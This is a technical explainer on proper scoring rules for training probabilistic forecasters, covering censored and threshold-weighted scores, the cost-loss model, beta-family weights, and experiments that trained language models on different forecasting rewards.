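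De Punder and colleagues object to this freedom to choose the second score, calling the choice arbitrary. It can determine which of two imperfect forecasters scores higher. Suppose the true chances of no flood, a severe flood and a catastrophic flood are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The first forecaster below has the right chance of a flood but thinks severe and catastrophic floods are equally likely. The second has the right ratio of severe to catastrophic floods but doubles the chance of a flood. The last three columns show how much less each earns on average than an honest forecaster who knows the true chances.

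| Forecast (none, severe, catastrophic) | Second score: log | Second score: Pelenis's rule | Second score: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

The first forecaster wins with the log score or Pelenis's rule, and the second wins with the Brier score. The second forecaster's entire loss comes from the added rule, so the trainer's original score doesn't affect it. A trainer could also shift the balance between the two forecasters by multiplying the added rule by any positive number.

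This objection matters little if the only aim is honesty, because the honest report is best under every version. It matters more for a model in training, which always makes some errors, because the second score determines how strongly the reward corrects one kind of error relative to another. The choice between the Brier and log scores has the same effect even without weights. In simulations by de Punder and colleagues, statistical tests based on the repaired scores were generally about as good at telling forecasts apart as tests based on their own method, censoring. They attribute this to the strengths of the log score inside the second rule.

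A trainer can avoid picking a second rule by adding the ordinary, unweighted score to the weighted one. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) trains models on such a sum, with a number γ that sets how much the weighted part counts. Adding a strictly proper score to a proper one gives a strictly proper score, so this also removes the blind spot. The forecaster must then also get the details outside the region right, which the trainer may or may not want.

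### When there is no best report to substitute

Properization fails if the flawed score has no best report. The linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, can be properized for some forecasts but not for others. For a yes-or-no forecast of a flood, the best report is always 0 or 1, so the scorer substitutes whichever is nearer to the stated probability. The properized score is then 1 if the outcome given the higher probability happens and 0 otherwise. This is the accuracy rate, which is proper but not strictly proper.

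For a continuous quantity, such as the water level, the linear score is the probability density the forecaster gave to the level that occurred. Suppose the forecaster's belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. Reporting it honestly scores 0.282 on average. Spreading all the probability evenly over a one-metre band around the most likely level scores 0.383, and a ten-centimetre band scores 0.3988. Narrower bands approach 0.3989 but never reach it. Because a narrower band can always score higher, there is no best report for the scorer to substitute for the forecaster's. Brehmer and Gneiting show that a score used in weather forecasting, the probability given to a window around the observed value, fails in the same way.

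The other example is the normalized squared error. The forecaster states a mean and a variance, and the reward is minus the squared error of the mean divided by the stated variance. If the stated mean is right and the true variance is 1, the average reward is −1 for honestly stating a variance of 1, −0.01 for stating 100, and −0.0001 for stating 10,000. Stating a larger variance always raises the average reward, so no report is best. A cap on the variance creates a best report, but the scorer then substitutes the cap for whatever variance the forecaster states. The properized score is therefore proper but does not depend on the stated variance.

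Outcome weights mostly avoid this problem. The reweighted forecast exists whenever the average weight Σ wⱼpⱼ is positive and finite. The average weight is zero if the unimportant outcomes have zero weight and the forecaster gives the region of interest no probability, and the scorer then has to divide by zero. The average can be infinite if the trainer weights each flood by the damage it does. This happens when the chance of damage above some large amount x falls only in proportion to 1/x, and then no best report exists. Capping the weights prevents this, but all disasters above the cap are then treated as equally important.

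## Scoring detail only in the outcomes that matter

The conditional score ignores how likely a flood is because it rescales the flood probabilities to add up to 1. A censored score also focuses on floods, but without rescaling. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only part of it. At the end of a medical study, for example, researchers know that the surviving patients have lived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. Similarly, when an outcome falls outside the region of interest, the scorer records only that it did.

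### Merging the unimportant outcomes

Suppose the river forecaster now predicts the week's highest water level in five bands. It gives a probability of 0.30 to low water (under 2 metres), 0.45 to normal water (2 to 3 metres), 0.15 to high water (3 to 4 metres), 0.08 to a severe flood (4 to 5 metres) and 0.02 to a catastrophic one (above 5 metres). The town cares only about floods, so the scorer does the following:

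1. Keep the two flood probabilities, 0.08 and 0.02, exactly as they are.
2. Add up the other three and give the total, 0.90, to a single outcome called "no flood".
3. Treat the observation the same way, so that low, normal and high water all become "no flood".
4. Apply an ordinary strictly proper score to the shortened forecast and the shortened observation.

With the log score, this gives the same rewards as the conditional score with a second log score added. The honest report again scores about −0.375 on average, while a report of 0.50 for dry weeks, 0.40 for a severe flood and 0.10 for a catastrophic one scores about −0.743.

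Diks and colleagues proposed this log version, the censored likelihood score, alongside the conditional score. For a continuous quantity, the reward is the log of the forecast density at the outcome if the outcome lands in the region. Otherwise, it is the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to outcomes outside the region. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, De Punder and colleagues extended the method to other strictly proper scores.

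They use a game with coloured balls to show why someone would want to discard information. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim draws a ball and wins a car if it is silver. He knows there are six balls but not how many of each colour, and he guesses one silver, four orange and one blue. His friend Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue.

| | Silver | Orange | Blue | Average log score | Average censored log score |
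|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.011 | −0.451 |
| Jim | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.330 | −0.451 |
| Pam | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.127 | −0.521 |

Pam wins under the ordinary log score because she is right about the blue balls, which come up half the time. But she thinks the chance of drawing silver and winning the car is twice what it is, while Jim has it exactly right. Once the scorer merges orange and blue into "not silver", Jim does as well as someone who knows how many balls of each color are in the vase.

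A forecaster who knew the true numbers would do best under either score. The choice between them matters only when every forecaster is wrong about something, which is usually the case, and always the case for a model in training.

### Partial weights and the proof

The region of interest need not have a sharp edge. Give each outcome i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. (If the weights are larger, the trainer can divide them all by the largest, so that 10 and 1 become 1 and 0.1.) The censored forecast c gives outcome i the probability

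cᵢ = wᵢpᵢ

and gives the remainder to the merged outcome, written ∗:

c∗ = 1 − Σ wⱼpⱼ

When outcome i happens, the reward is

wᵢ · S(c, i) + (1 − wᵢ) · S(c, ∗)

It is as if the scorer tossed a biased coin after each outcome. With probability wᵢ it would score the outcome as it is, and otherwise it would score it as ∗. The formula pays the average over the two results, so no actual coin is necessary. For the log score, after dropping a term that does not depend on the forecast, the reward is

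wᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) log(1 − Σ wⱼpⱼ)

The proof by de Punder and colleagues has two steps. First, take a forecaster who believes q and average the reward over what it expects to happen:

E = Σ wᵢqᵢ S(c, i) + (1 − Σ wᵢqᵢ) S(c, ∗)

Each score is multiplied by the probability that the forecaster's censored belief gives to that outcome. These probabilities already add up to 1, because the probability that the weights remove from the individual outcomes goes to ∗. The forecaster is therefore scored by an ordinary strictly proper rule on the shortened list of outcomes, so its expected score is highest exactly when its censored report matches its censored belief.

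The two censored forecasts match only if wᵢpᵢ = wᵢqᵢ for every outcome, so the original forecasts must have pᵢ = qᵢ wherever the weight is positive. The forecaster can divide the remaining probability among the zero-weight outcomes in any way without changing the reward.

Holzmann and Klar call a score with this property strictly locally proper. It depends only on the probabilities the forecast gives inside the region. An honest report scores highest, and any other report that scores as high must match the honest one throughout the region. The conditional score meets this last requirement only if the trainer adds a second rule, while censoring meets it without one because the trainer's original score also covers the merged outcome.

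The next table shows the average log score that the river forecaster loses by making one mistake in an otherwise honest report. Floods always have a weight of 1, and each column gives the three dry levels a different weight.

| Mistake | Weight 1 on dry levels | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the chances of low and normal water | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Thinks severe and catastrophic floods are equally likely | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
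| Puts the chance of a flood at 50% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The first column shows the ordinary log score, which ranks a forecaster that confuses low water with normal water below one that forecasts more than double the true chance of a catastrophe. Censoring reverses this ranking.

However, the penalty for flood mistakes is the same in all three columns. Censoring makes floods relatively more important only by reducing the penalty for other mistakes. One argument for outcome weights was that an ordinary score rewards a model little for getting rare disasters right, and censoring does not change that. The reward may become less noisy, since luck in predicting dry-week water levels no longer affects it, but the signal about catastrophes is as weak as before.

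The evaluator must also fix the region without looking at the forecast. De Punder and colleagues discuss a censored log score by Mitchell and Weale in which the region is the central part of whatever distribution the forecaster reports. Mitchell and Weale did not intend it for comparing forecasters. Suppose the region is the middle half of the reported distribution, and the forecaster believes the water level follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. An honest report scores −0.84 on average. Reporting a standard deviation of 0.71 metres raises the average to −0.68, because the density inside the region rises, while an outcome outside it still scores log 0.5 no matter how often outcomes fall there.

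### Weighting cut-offs instead of outcomes

The log score gives no credit for near misses. If the river peaks at 4.1 metres, a forecast concentrated around 4.3 metres may score no higher than one concentrated around 7 metres. The CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all possible cut-off levels, accounts for distance, and some ways of weighting it keep it proper.

The threshold-weighted version multiplies each of those Brier scores by a weight that depends on the cut-off level:

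reward = −∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the river stays at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Allen and colleagues trace the idea to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. Gneiting and Ranjan later developed it as an alternative to multiplying scores by outcome weights.

For simplicity, this example uses four cut-offs. The stated chances come from the honest forecast above, and the town gives weight only to levels at which it floods.

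| Cut-off | Stated chance of exceeding it | Weight | Brier score if the river peaks at 2.5 m | Brier score if it peaks at 4.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.70 | 0 | −0.0900 | −0.0900 |
| 3 m | 0.25 | 0 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 |
| 4 m | 0.10 | 1 | −0.0100 | −0.8100 |
| 5 m | 0.02 | 1 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
| Weighted sum | | | −0.0104 | −0.8104 |

Each row is a separate yes-or-no question with a proper score. Its weight is a question weight because it stays the same whichever answer turns out to be right. The total score is therefore proper, since any sum of proper scores with fixed positive weights is proper. Dry weeks still count. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance of exceeding 4 metres would have lost 0.25 on that row when the river peaked at 2.5 metres.

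These weights can also be larger than 1, which gives catastrophes the extra emphasis the trainer originally wanted. With a weight of 10 on the 5-metre row, the penalty for any error in the forecast chance of a catastrophe is ten times as large, and honest forecasts still get the best expected score. The penalty stays small, though, because the Brier score squares an already small error. Reporting 1% instead of 2% adds an expected penalty of 0.0001 on that row with a weight of 1, and 0.001 with a weight of 10.

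Allen and colleagues show that the same score can also be described in a way that is closer to censoring. If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the scorer can raise every value below the threshold to the threshold, in both the forecast and the observation, and then compute the ordinary CRPS. This is convenient when a forecast is a set of simulations, as it usually is in weather forecasting.

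Suppose five simulations put the river's peak at 2.0, 2.8, 3.5, 4.2 and 5.0 metres, and the real peak is 4.6. With a threshold of 4 metres, the simulated peaks become 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.2 and 5.0. Their average distance from 4.6 is 0.52, and half the average distance between two of them, drawn at random with repeats allowed, is 0.176. The reward is the second number minus the first, or −0.344. It would be the same if the first simulation had put the peak at 3.9 metres instead of 2.0. Other weights stretch the scale instead of cutting it off, so that a weight of 10 makes one metre of water count as ten.

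### Tails and central intervals

Moving all the low values to the threshold is a form of censoring that gives the merged outcome a location. The location is necessary because the CRPS measures distances, and the distance between 4.5 metres and "no flood" is undefined. For a region with one edge, such as all levels above 4 metres, de Punder and colleagues show that the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored CRPS are identical. Holzmann and Klar had already proved that the threshold-weighted score is strictly locally proper for such regions.

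The two scores differ when the region has both a lower and an upper limit. De Punder and colleagues give the example of a tuber grower who wants the greenhouse to stay between 16 and 20 degrees. The threshold-weighted score treats anything colder than 16 as 16 and anything hotter than 20 as 20. This creates two merged outcomes instead of one, so the score still depends on how the forecast divides the probability outside that range between too cold and too hot.

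They construct a case in which this changes which forecast wins. In the greenhouse example, suppose the temperature can be in one of three bands, 12–16, 16–20 or 20–24 degrees, and is equally likely to be anywhere within a band. The last two columns show how much worse each forecast scores than the true probabilities would.

| | Too cold | 16–20 degrees | Too hot | Loss, threshold-weighted CRPS | Loss, censored CRPS |
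|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| First forecast | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 |
| Second forecast | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.053 | 0.013 |

The first forecast is exactly right about the interval, yet the second gets a better threshold-weighted score. To censor the CRPS here, the scorer places a fixed share of the probability outside the interval at each edge (half at each in the table), regardless of how the forecast divided it, so the first forecast is no longer penalized.

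De Punder and colleagues call the threshold-weighted result a localization bias, but they accept that the grower may have reasons to prefer that score. Someone deciding between heating the greenhouse and opening the vents needs to know whether a temperature outside the interval will be too low or too high. The score also does not threaten honesty, since the threshold-weighted CRPS is proper for every set of non-negative weights. It scores slightly more detail than the interval requires, which may well be an advantage in training.

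### The forecasts that nobody rewards

With a weight of zero on dry weeks, the river forecaster can report a 90% chance of low water and no chance of normal or high water, and earn the same reward as it would by being honest. A person might report the honest numbers anyway, but training with this reward won't correct a model when those numbers drift. A farmer who later uses the forecast to plan irrigation may therefore be relying on probabilities that training never checked.

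A trainer who needs these forecasts can add an unweighted score, or give every outcome some positive weight. For the CRPS, a single weighting can do both. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, point out that a weight of 1 below the threshold and 2 above it gives the ordinary CRPS plus the threshold-weighted one. They add that the user of the forecasts should ideally choose the weights, and that the forecaster should not. A forecaster who could choose might pick the region where its forecasts looked best.

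### Which AI forecasters this suits

Censoring discards some of a forecast's detail, so it suits models that output a distribution. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes one such language model, trained by Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. The model answers questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" It receives a summary of research on the question and predicts when the event will next occur, using a mixture of several distributions. Each distribution represents a scenario, such as a quick agreement or a long stalemate, and the model sets their shapes and weights. Software then calculates from the mixture the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

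Mantic trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way on about 10,000 questions. The reward was the Brier score of the final yes-or-no probability, which is equivalent to a threshold-weighted CRPS with all the weight on one cut-off, the deadline. If two distributions both put the chance of the event before 31 December at 35%, they receive the same reward, even if one places most of that 35% in the first week of October and the other in the last week of December. Training on many deadlines may still teach the model something about timing. But if the model receives the deadline before it describes the distribution, the reward depends only on the distribution's value at that one point.

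A censored score could use more of the forecast distribution. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) apply the method of de Punder and colleagues to forecasts of when an event will happen. They keep the forecast up to a deadline and merge all later dates into one outcome, "not yet". With the log score, if the event happens on 10 November, the forecaster earns the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to that day. If nothing has happened by 31 December, the forecaster in the example earns log 0.65. The reward therefore depends on the forecast of the event's timing before the deadline, as well as the chance given to it happening by then.

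This also avoids the mistake of scoring only questions that have already resolved. A forecast of when a country will have a civil war can be scored today, because "not yet" is a legitimate outcome. The score doesn't measure accuracy for the years after the closing date, and Jonkers and colleagues claim strictness only for the part of the distribution the data can reveal.

When closing dates vary at random, the method also assumes that the closing date provides no information about when the event will happen beyond what the forecaster already has. A question writer who already knows the answer and sets the deadline just after the event would violate this assumption.

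Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. The censored log score is as unbounded as the ordinary one, so a censored CRPS, which moves every date after the deadline to the deadline itself, may be safer for a model like this. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic is also training models on numerical questions, such as those about economic indicators, and on multiple-choice questions. A trainer could weight the scoring of numerical questions towards outcomes such as high inflation, and merge the unimportant options in multiple-choice questions.

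Many AI forecasters, such as the model that Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket questions, give only a single probability for a yes-or-no question. If the region of interest is "yes", the only outcome left to merge is "no", so the censored score equals the ordinary score. To emphasize some errors over others on such questions, a trainer has to weight the stated probabilities instead.

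## Weighting decision thresholds in yes-or-no forecasts

With only two outcomes, there is nothing to censor, so the trainer has to choose which stated probabilities to weight. The right choice depends on how high the probability must be before the forecast's users would act.

### The user who pays to avoid a loss

Meteorologists describe such users with the cost-loss model. Before the outcome is known, a user can pay a cost C for protection. Without protection, the user loses L if the event happens. In the simplest version protection always works, so a user who pays loses C whatever happens, and a user who doesn't pay loses pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. Paying is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

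p > C/L

Suppose evacuating the town costs 1 million and a catastrophic flood without an evacuation costs 20 million. The town should then evacuate when the risk is above 5%. If the flood would cost 100 million and the evacuation still cost 1 million, the threshold would fall to 1%. If both costs instead rose fivefold, the threshold would stay at 5%. High stakes therefore lead to a low threshold as long as protection is cheap compared with the loss.

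Thresholds can also be high. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, give the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model to paying for a review of a doubtful case, where C is the cost of the review and L the loss it prevents. (Rewards that let a language model decline to answer create a similar threshold, but there the model also chooses the claim.)

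To turn one user into a scoring rule, the scorer counts only the losses that a perfect forecast would have avoided. A town that evacuates before a dry week wastes C. A town that stays put before a flood loses L when it could have paid C, so its avoidable loss is L − C. Dividing by L, and writing θ for the threshold C/L, gives a reward of

- −θ if the event does not happen and the stated probability was above θ,
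- −(1 − θ) if the event happens and the stated probability was θ or lower,
- 0 otherwise.

If a forecaster believes the risk is 2% and a town's threshold is 5%, any report up to 5% earns −0.019 on average (0.02 × 0.95), and any higher report earns −0.049 (0.98 × 0.05). The honest report of 2% therefore ties for the best average score with other reports, such as 0% and 4.9%. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because the town only needs to know which side of 5% the risk is on.

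### Adding up the users

A forecast usually has many users with different thresholds, and the honest probability is the best report for all of them at once. A sum of their rewards, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, is therefore also proper. If m(θ) is the weight on users with threshold θ, the forecaster's reward is

−∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) m(θ) dθ if the event happens

−∫₀ᵖ θ m(θ) dθ if it does not

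The first integral covers users with thresholds above the stated probability p, who needed precautions but took none. The second covers users with thresholds below p, who took precautions they didn't need.

If every threshold has the same weight, m(θ) = 2, the integrals come to −(1 − p)² and −p², which is the Brier score. A trainer who uses it therefore treats a user who acts at 5% and a user who acts at 50% as equally important. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit the integral formula to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989). Schervish showed that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, so choosing such a score means choosing threshold weights.

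Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show how the weights act on a forecaster. For someone who believes q and reports p, the slope of the expected reward is

(q − p) · m(p)

The factor q − p always gives an incentive to move towards the honest report, and the weight determines how strong that incentive is at each probability. For the Brier score the weight is 2 everywhere. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 101 at 1%. As long as every interval of the probability scale has some weight, only the honest report maximizes the expected score, so the score is strictly proper.

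### Which weights to choose

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) proposes weighting each threshold by the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the average stakes of such decisions. In the cost-loss model, the stakes are L.

For example, suppose the river forecast has three users. The town could lose 20 million in a flood and evacuates at 5%. A farmer can pay 20,000 to move cattle worth 100,000, so the farmer's threshold is 20%. A festival organizer can cancel for 300,000 and would otherwise lose 500,000 in a flood, so the organizer's threshold is 60%. In a wet week, the forecaster believes the risk is 8%. If it reports 4%, the town doesn't evacuate, and the users lose 600,000 more on average than they would with an honest forecast. If it reports 30%, the farmer moves the cattle even though the risk is below the farmer's threshold,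 and the users lose only 12,000 more on average.

A reward that adds up these losses penalizes the understatement 50 times as much as the overstatement. The trainer who wanted to multiply the reward after a flood was seeking a similar effect, but this reward gives the forecaster no reason to exaggerate. With only three users, however, any report between 5% and 20% would earn the same reward, so in practice a trainer would spread the weight over the whole range of thresholds.

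Levinstein's house fire example shows why a low decision threshold does not justify unlimited weight near zero. A homeowner would pay much more for insurance at a yearly fire risk of 1% than at 0.01%, but would treat risks of one in a million and one in ten million alike. The log score's weight keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, which suits the homeowner down to some small probability but overstates how much precision matters below that.

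The choice of weights can change which forecast ranks first. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, meteorologists edit automated thunderstorm forecasts by hand before publication. In the summer of 2022–23, they often capped the probability just below 30% to match a warning category called "thunderstorms possible". Loveday and colleagues at the Bureau found that, for next-day forecasts over the tropical seas north of Australia, the edited forecasts were worse than the automated ones for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, and as good or better at all other thresholds. A proper score with its weight on thresholds around 25% would therefore favour the automated system, and one with its weight around 40% would favour the meteorologists.

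Ehm and colleagues propose plotting a forecast's average score at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecast is better at every threshold, it is better under every proper score. If the curves cross, which forecast scores better depends on how the thresholds are weighted. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows such a crossing for two solar flare forecasts.

The differences can be large for human forecasters too. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who had answered the same 21 questions about world events. The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, partly because one volunteer who liked extreme probabilities came third under one and last under the other. In a larger group of 624 volunteers, the average forecast beat 519 of them under the Brier score but only 333 under a score that emphasizes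 low probabilities. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, and the second score penalized it heavily when something did.

### A family of weights

Buja and colleagues propose a convenient set of weights with two adjustable numbers:

m(θ) = θ^(α − 1) · (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

This is the shape of a beta distribution, so the scores are called the beta family. Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score (up to a constant factor), and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If α is smaller than β, low thresholds have more weight than high ones. When both are positive, the weighted average threshold is α/(α + β), so Beta(2, 38) has an average of 5%, matching the town's. Beta(5, 95) has the same average but concentrates the weight closer to it.

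Buja and colleagues advise against concentrating the weight narrowly around one threshold when users are unsure how to weigh false positives against false negatives, because the forecast should then be accurate over a range of thresholds. Even when the threshold is known, very narrow weights make the score almost constant across most of the probability scale. Merkle and Steyvers calculate that under Beta(30, 90), which centres on 25%, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 85% score practically the same. They call such a rule "practically non-strict". A language model trained on it would learn little when its forecasts were far above 25%, even though the honest report would still be the unique best one.

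### How outcome weights become threshold weights

A trainer who multiplies the Brier score by w after a flood and then properizes the result also chooses a set of threshold weights. We can derive these weights by combining Brehmer and Gneiting's theorem with the integral formula above.

Write D = 1 + (w − 1)p. The scorer replaces the stated probability p by the report that would have earned the most under the multiplied score, which is wp/D. After a dry week, the corrected reward is the Brier score of that substitute:

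−(wp/D)²

Differentiating with respect to p gives −2w²p/D³. According to the integral formula, the slope of any proper score after a dry week is −p · m(p). Setting the two equal gives

m(p) = 2w² / (1 + (w − 1)p)³

The reward after a flood gives the same m(p). That reward is −w((1 − p)/D)², and its slope is 2w²(1 − p)/D³, which equals (1 − p) · m(p).

When w is 1, the weight is 2 everywhere and the score is the Brier score. When w is 10, the weight is 200 for thresholds close to zero, 66 at 5%, 1.2 at 50% and 0.2 close to 100%. This gives thresholds below about 40% more weight than the Brier score does, and higher thresholds less.

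The cost-loss model explains this pattern. The Brier score corresponds to users whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If a missed flood becomes ten times as bad for them while a false alarm stays as bad as before, they all act at lower probabilities. Someone who used to act at 50% now acts at 9%, and someone who used to act at 90% now acts at 47%. The thresholds now cluster at the low end, and the users with the lowest thresholds also have the most at stake.

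Choosing the threshold weights directly allows more control than using a single multiplier, which always puts the most weight next to zero. A beta score, for example, can put the most weight at 5% and less on either side. The same derivation works for the log score, where the correction multiplies the usual weight by w/D. For w = 10, that factor falls from 10 near a probability of zero to 1 near certainty.

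### Training a language model on different weights

All these scores have the same best report, so an ideal forecaster would behave the same way under each, but whether a real model does has to be tested. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper rewards and kept everything else the same. The rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score (which moderately favours thresholds near 50%), Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 8).

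The questions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026, came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The model saw summaries of articles published before the forecast date, reasoned about them and stated a probability. The answer was yes for 27.0% of the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions. Turtel and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that compares the rewards of eight responses per question without dividing by their spread.

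The next table, calculated from the weight formulas, shows the share of each score's total weight in each threshold range. The log score has infinite total weight, so its row covers only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, the limits that Turtel and colleagues imposed. The last row, which was not part of the experiment, is the corrected Brier score with a weight of 10 on "yes".

| Score | Below 5% | 5–20% | 20–50% | Above 50% |
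|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 29% | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| Brier | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Spherical | 3% | 11% | 36% | 50% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 7% | 49% | 42% | 2% |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected Brier, weight 10 | 53% | 35% | 10% | 2% |

Beta(2, 8) is the reward designed to emphasize low probabilities. Its average threshold is 20%, so it suits a user for whom a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

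For the test, each model made five forecasts per question, and Turtel and colleagues scored all of them. They sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability and measured the average calibration error. The last column gives each model's score under the Beta(2, 8) rule, whichever reward the model was trained on.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Beta(2, 8) score |
|---|---|---|---|
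| Log | −0.1653 | 0.0434 | −0.0993 |
| Brier | −0.1648 | 0.0568 | −0.0996 |
| Spherical | −0.1680 | 0.0538 | −0.1017 |
| Beta(2, 8) | −0.1677 | 0.0449 | −0.1003 |
| Beta(8, 8) | −0.1731 | 0.0954 | −0.1093 |
| No training | −0.1861 | 0.1099 | −0.1067 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would easily explain. The model trained on Beta(2, 8) also had the second-lowest calibration error and a Brier score close to that of the model trained on the Brier score itself, so training on Beta(2, 8) did no obvious harm.

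However, the emphasis on low probabilities brought no clear benefit either. The models trained on the log and Brier scores slightly outperformed the Beta(2, 8) model on the Beta(2, 8) score, where one would expect it to do best. When Turtel and colleagues took only one forecast per question, the Beta(2, 8) model came first, with −0.0976 against −0.0991 for the log model. When they took the median of five forecasts, the Brier model led. The differences are small and the order changes with the method of evaluation, so the results don't favour any of the three models.

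The model trained on Beta(8, 8) had the worst Brier score and calibration of the five, and on the Beta(2, 8) score it did worse than the model with no training. This is probably because less than half a percent of the weight in Beta(8, 8) lies below 20%, where many good forecasts belong because most answers in the set are no. The Beta(8, 8) model also came last of the five on the score it was trained on.

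### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also estimated where the improvements came from, using a statistical model that divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how closely the forecasts follow evidence that bears on the outcome, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. The figures below are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier error, and a negative number means that part got worse.

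| Reward in training | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Beta(2, 8) reduced bias the most, though the log score did almost as well and the two were hardly distinguishable in the analysis. The clearest contrast is between the Brier score, which led to better use of evidence, and the log score, which led to steadier forecasts. The better choice depends on how people use the model. Steadiness matters more to a town that acts on a single forecast than to a user who can remove much of the noise by averaging many.

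These comparisons mostly rest on one training run per reward, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the gaps. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier runs, three times each. The three Brier runs ranged from −0.1682 to −0.1635 in Brier score, a wider range than the gap between the Brier and Beta(2, 8) models in the main comparison. On average, the log runs had a slightly better Brier score than the Brier runs (−0.1651 against −0.1662). The contrast between information and noise held up in the repeated runs, which makes it the most reliable of the differences between rewards, but those runs did not include Beta(2, 8).

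Turtel and colleagues also used only one model, one set of questions and one group of training settings, which they did not tune for each reward. The amount of reasoning varied too, with the Beta(8, 8) model writing about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) per response and the spherical model about 360. They warn that Beta(2, 8) may be especially sensitive to how often the answer is yes.

Buja and colleagues would not have been surprised by a small benefit from threshold weights, because they expected such weights to help most when a model is too simple to get every probability right. A straight-line model that cannot fit the whole scale must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A more flexible model can be accurate at 5% without losing accuracy at 60%, so it has less to gain. A language model with 120 billion parameters is presumably closer to the flexible kind, although limited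 training can also force it to improve at some probabilities before others.

### What remains untested

None of this shows whether threshold weights make a model better at forecasting high-stakes events. The test questions covered ordinary news in politics, business, science and sport, and Turtel and colleagues did not rate the stakes of any outcome. They also reported averages over all questions, without a Murphy diagram to show how well the forecasts would have served users with particular decision thresholds.

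Beta(2, 8) is a weak test for catastrophes because its weight falls to zero as the threshold approaches zero. When their total weights are equal, it puts less emphasis than the Brier score on thresholds below about 1.5%. This would include the threshold of a town that evacuates at a 1% risk. The corrected Brier score with a weight of 10 puts more than half of its weight below 5%, but it was not among the five rewards.

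Threshold weights also depend only on the probability, not on the subject of the question. A 4% forecast of a celebrity divorce and a 4% forecast of a dam failure have the same weight, and the news contains many more questions like the first. A trainer who cares more about dams also has to give dam questions a larger question weight or find more of them.

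## The case for an unweighted score, and what experiments show

A trainer can also keep an ordinary Brier or log score, without weighting it. The forecaster then reports its honest 10%, and the people who read the forecast decide whether to act on it. The same forecast works for all three users in the earlier example. The town acts because its threshold is 5%, while the farmer and the festival organizer carry on.

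Stakes can also change after training. Suppose the town builds a levee that cuts the loss from a flood from 20 million to 5 million. An evacuation still costs 1 million, so the town's threshold for evacuating rises from 5% to 20%, and it should no longer evacuate when the forecast is 10%. The forecast doesn't need to change. But if training had made the forecaster especially precise around 5%, that precision would no longer be near the town's threshold.

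Separating the forecast from the decision also makes mistakes easier to find. Anyone can check the flood record to see whether floods follow forecasts of 10% about one time in ten. The town council has to debate whether 20 million was the right value for the harm, because the record can't show that. When outcome weights mix that value into the reported probability, nobody can check the forecast or the value separately.

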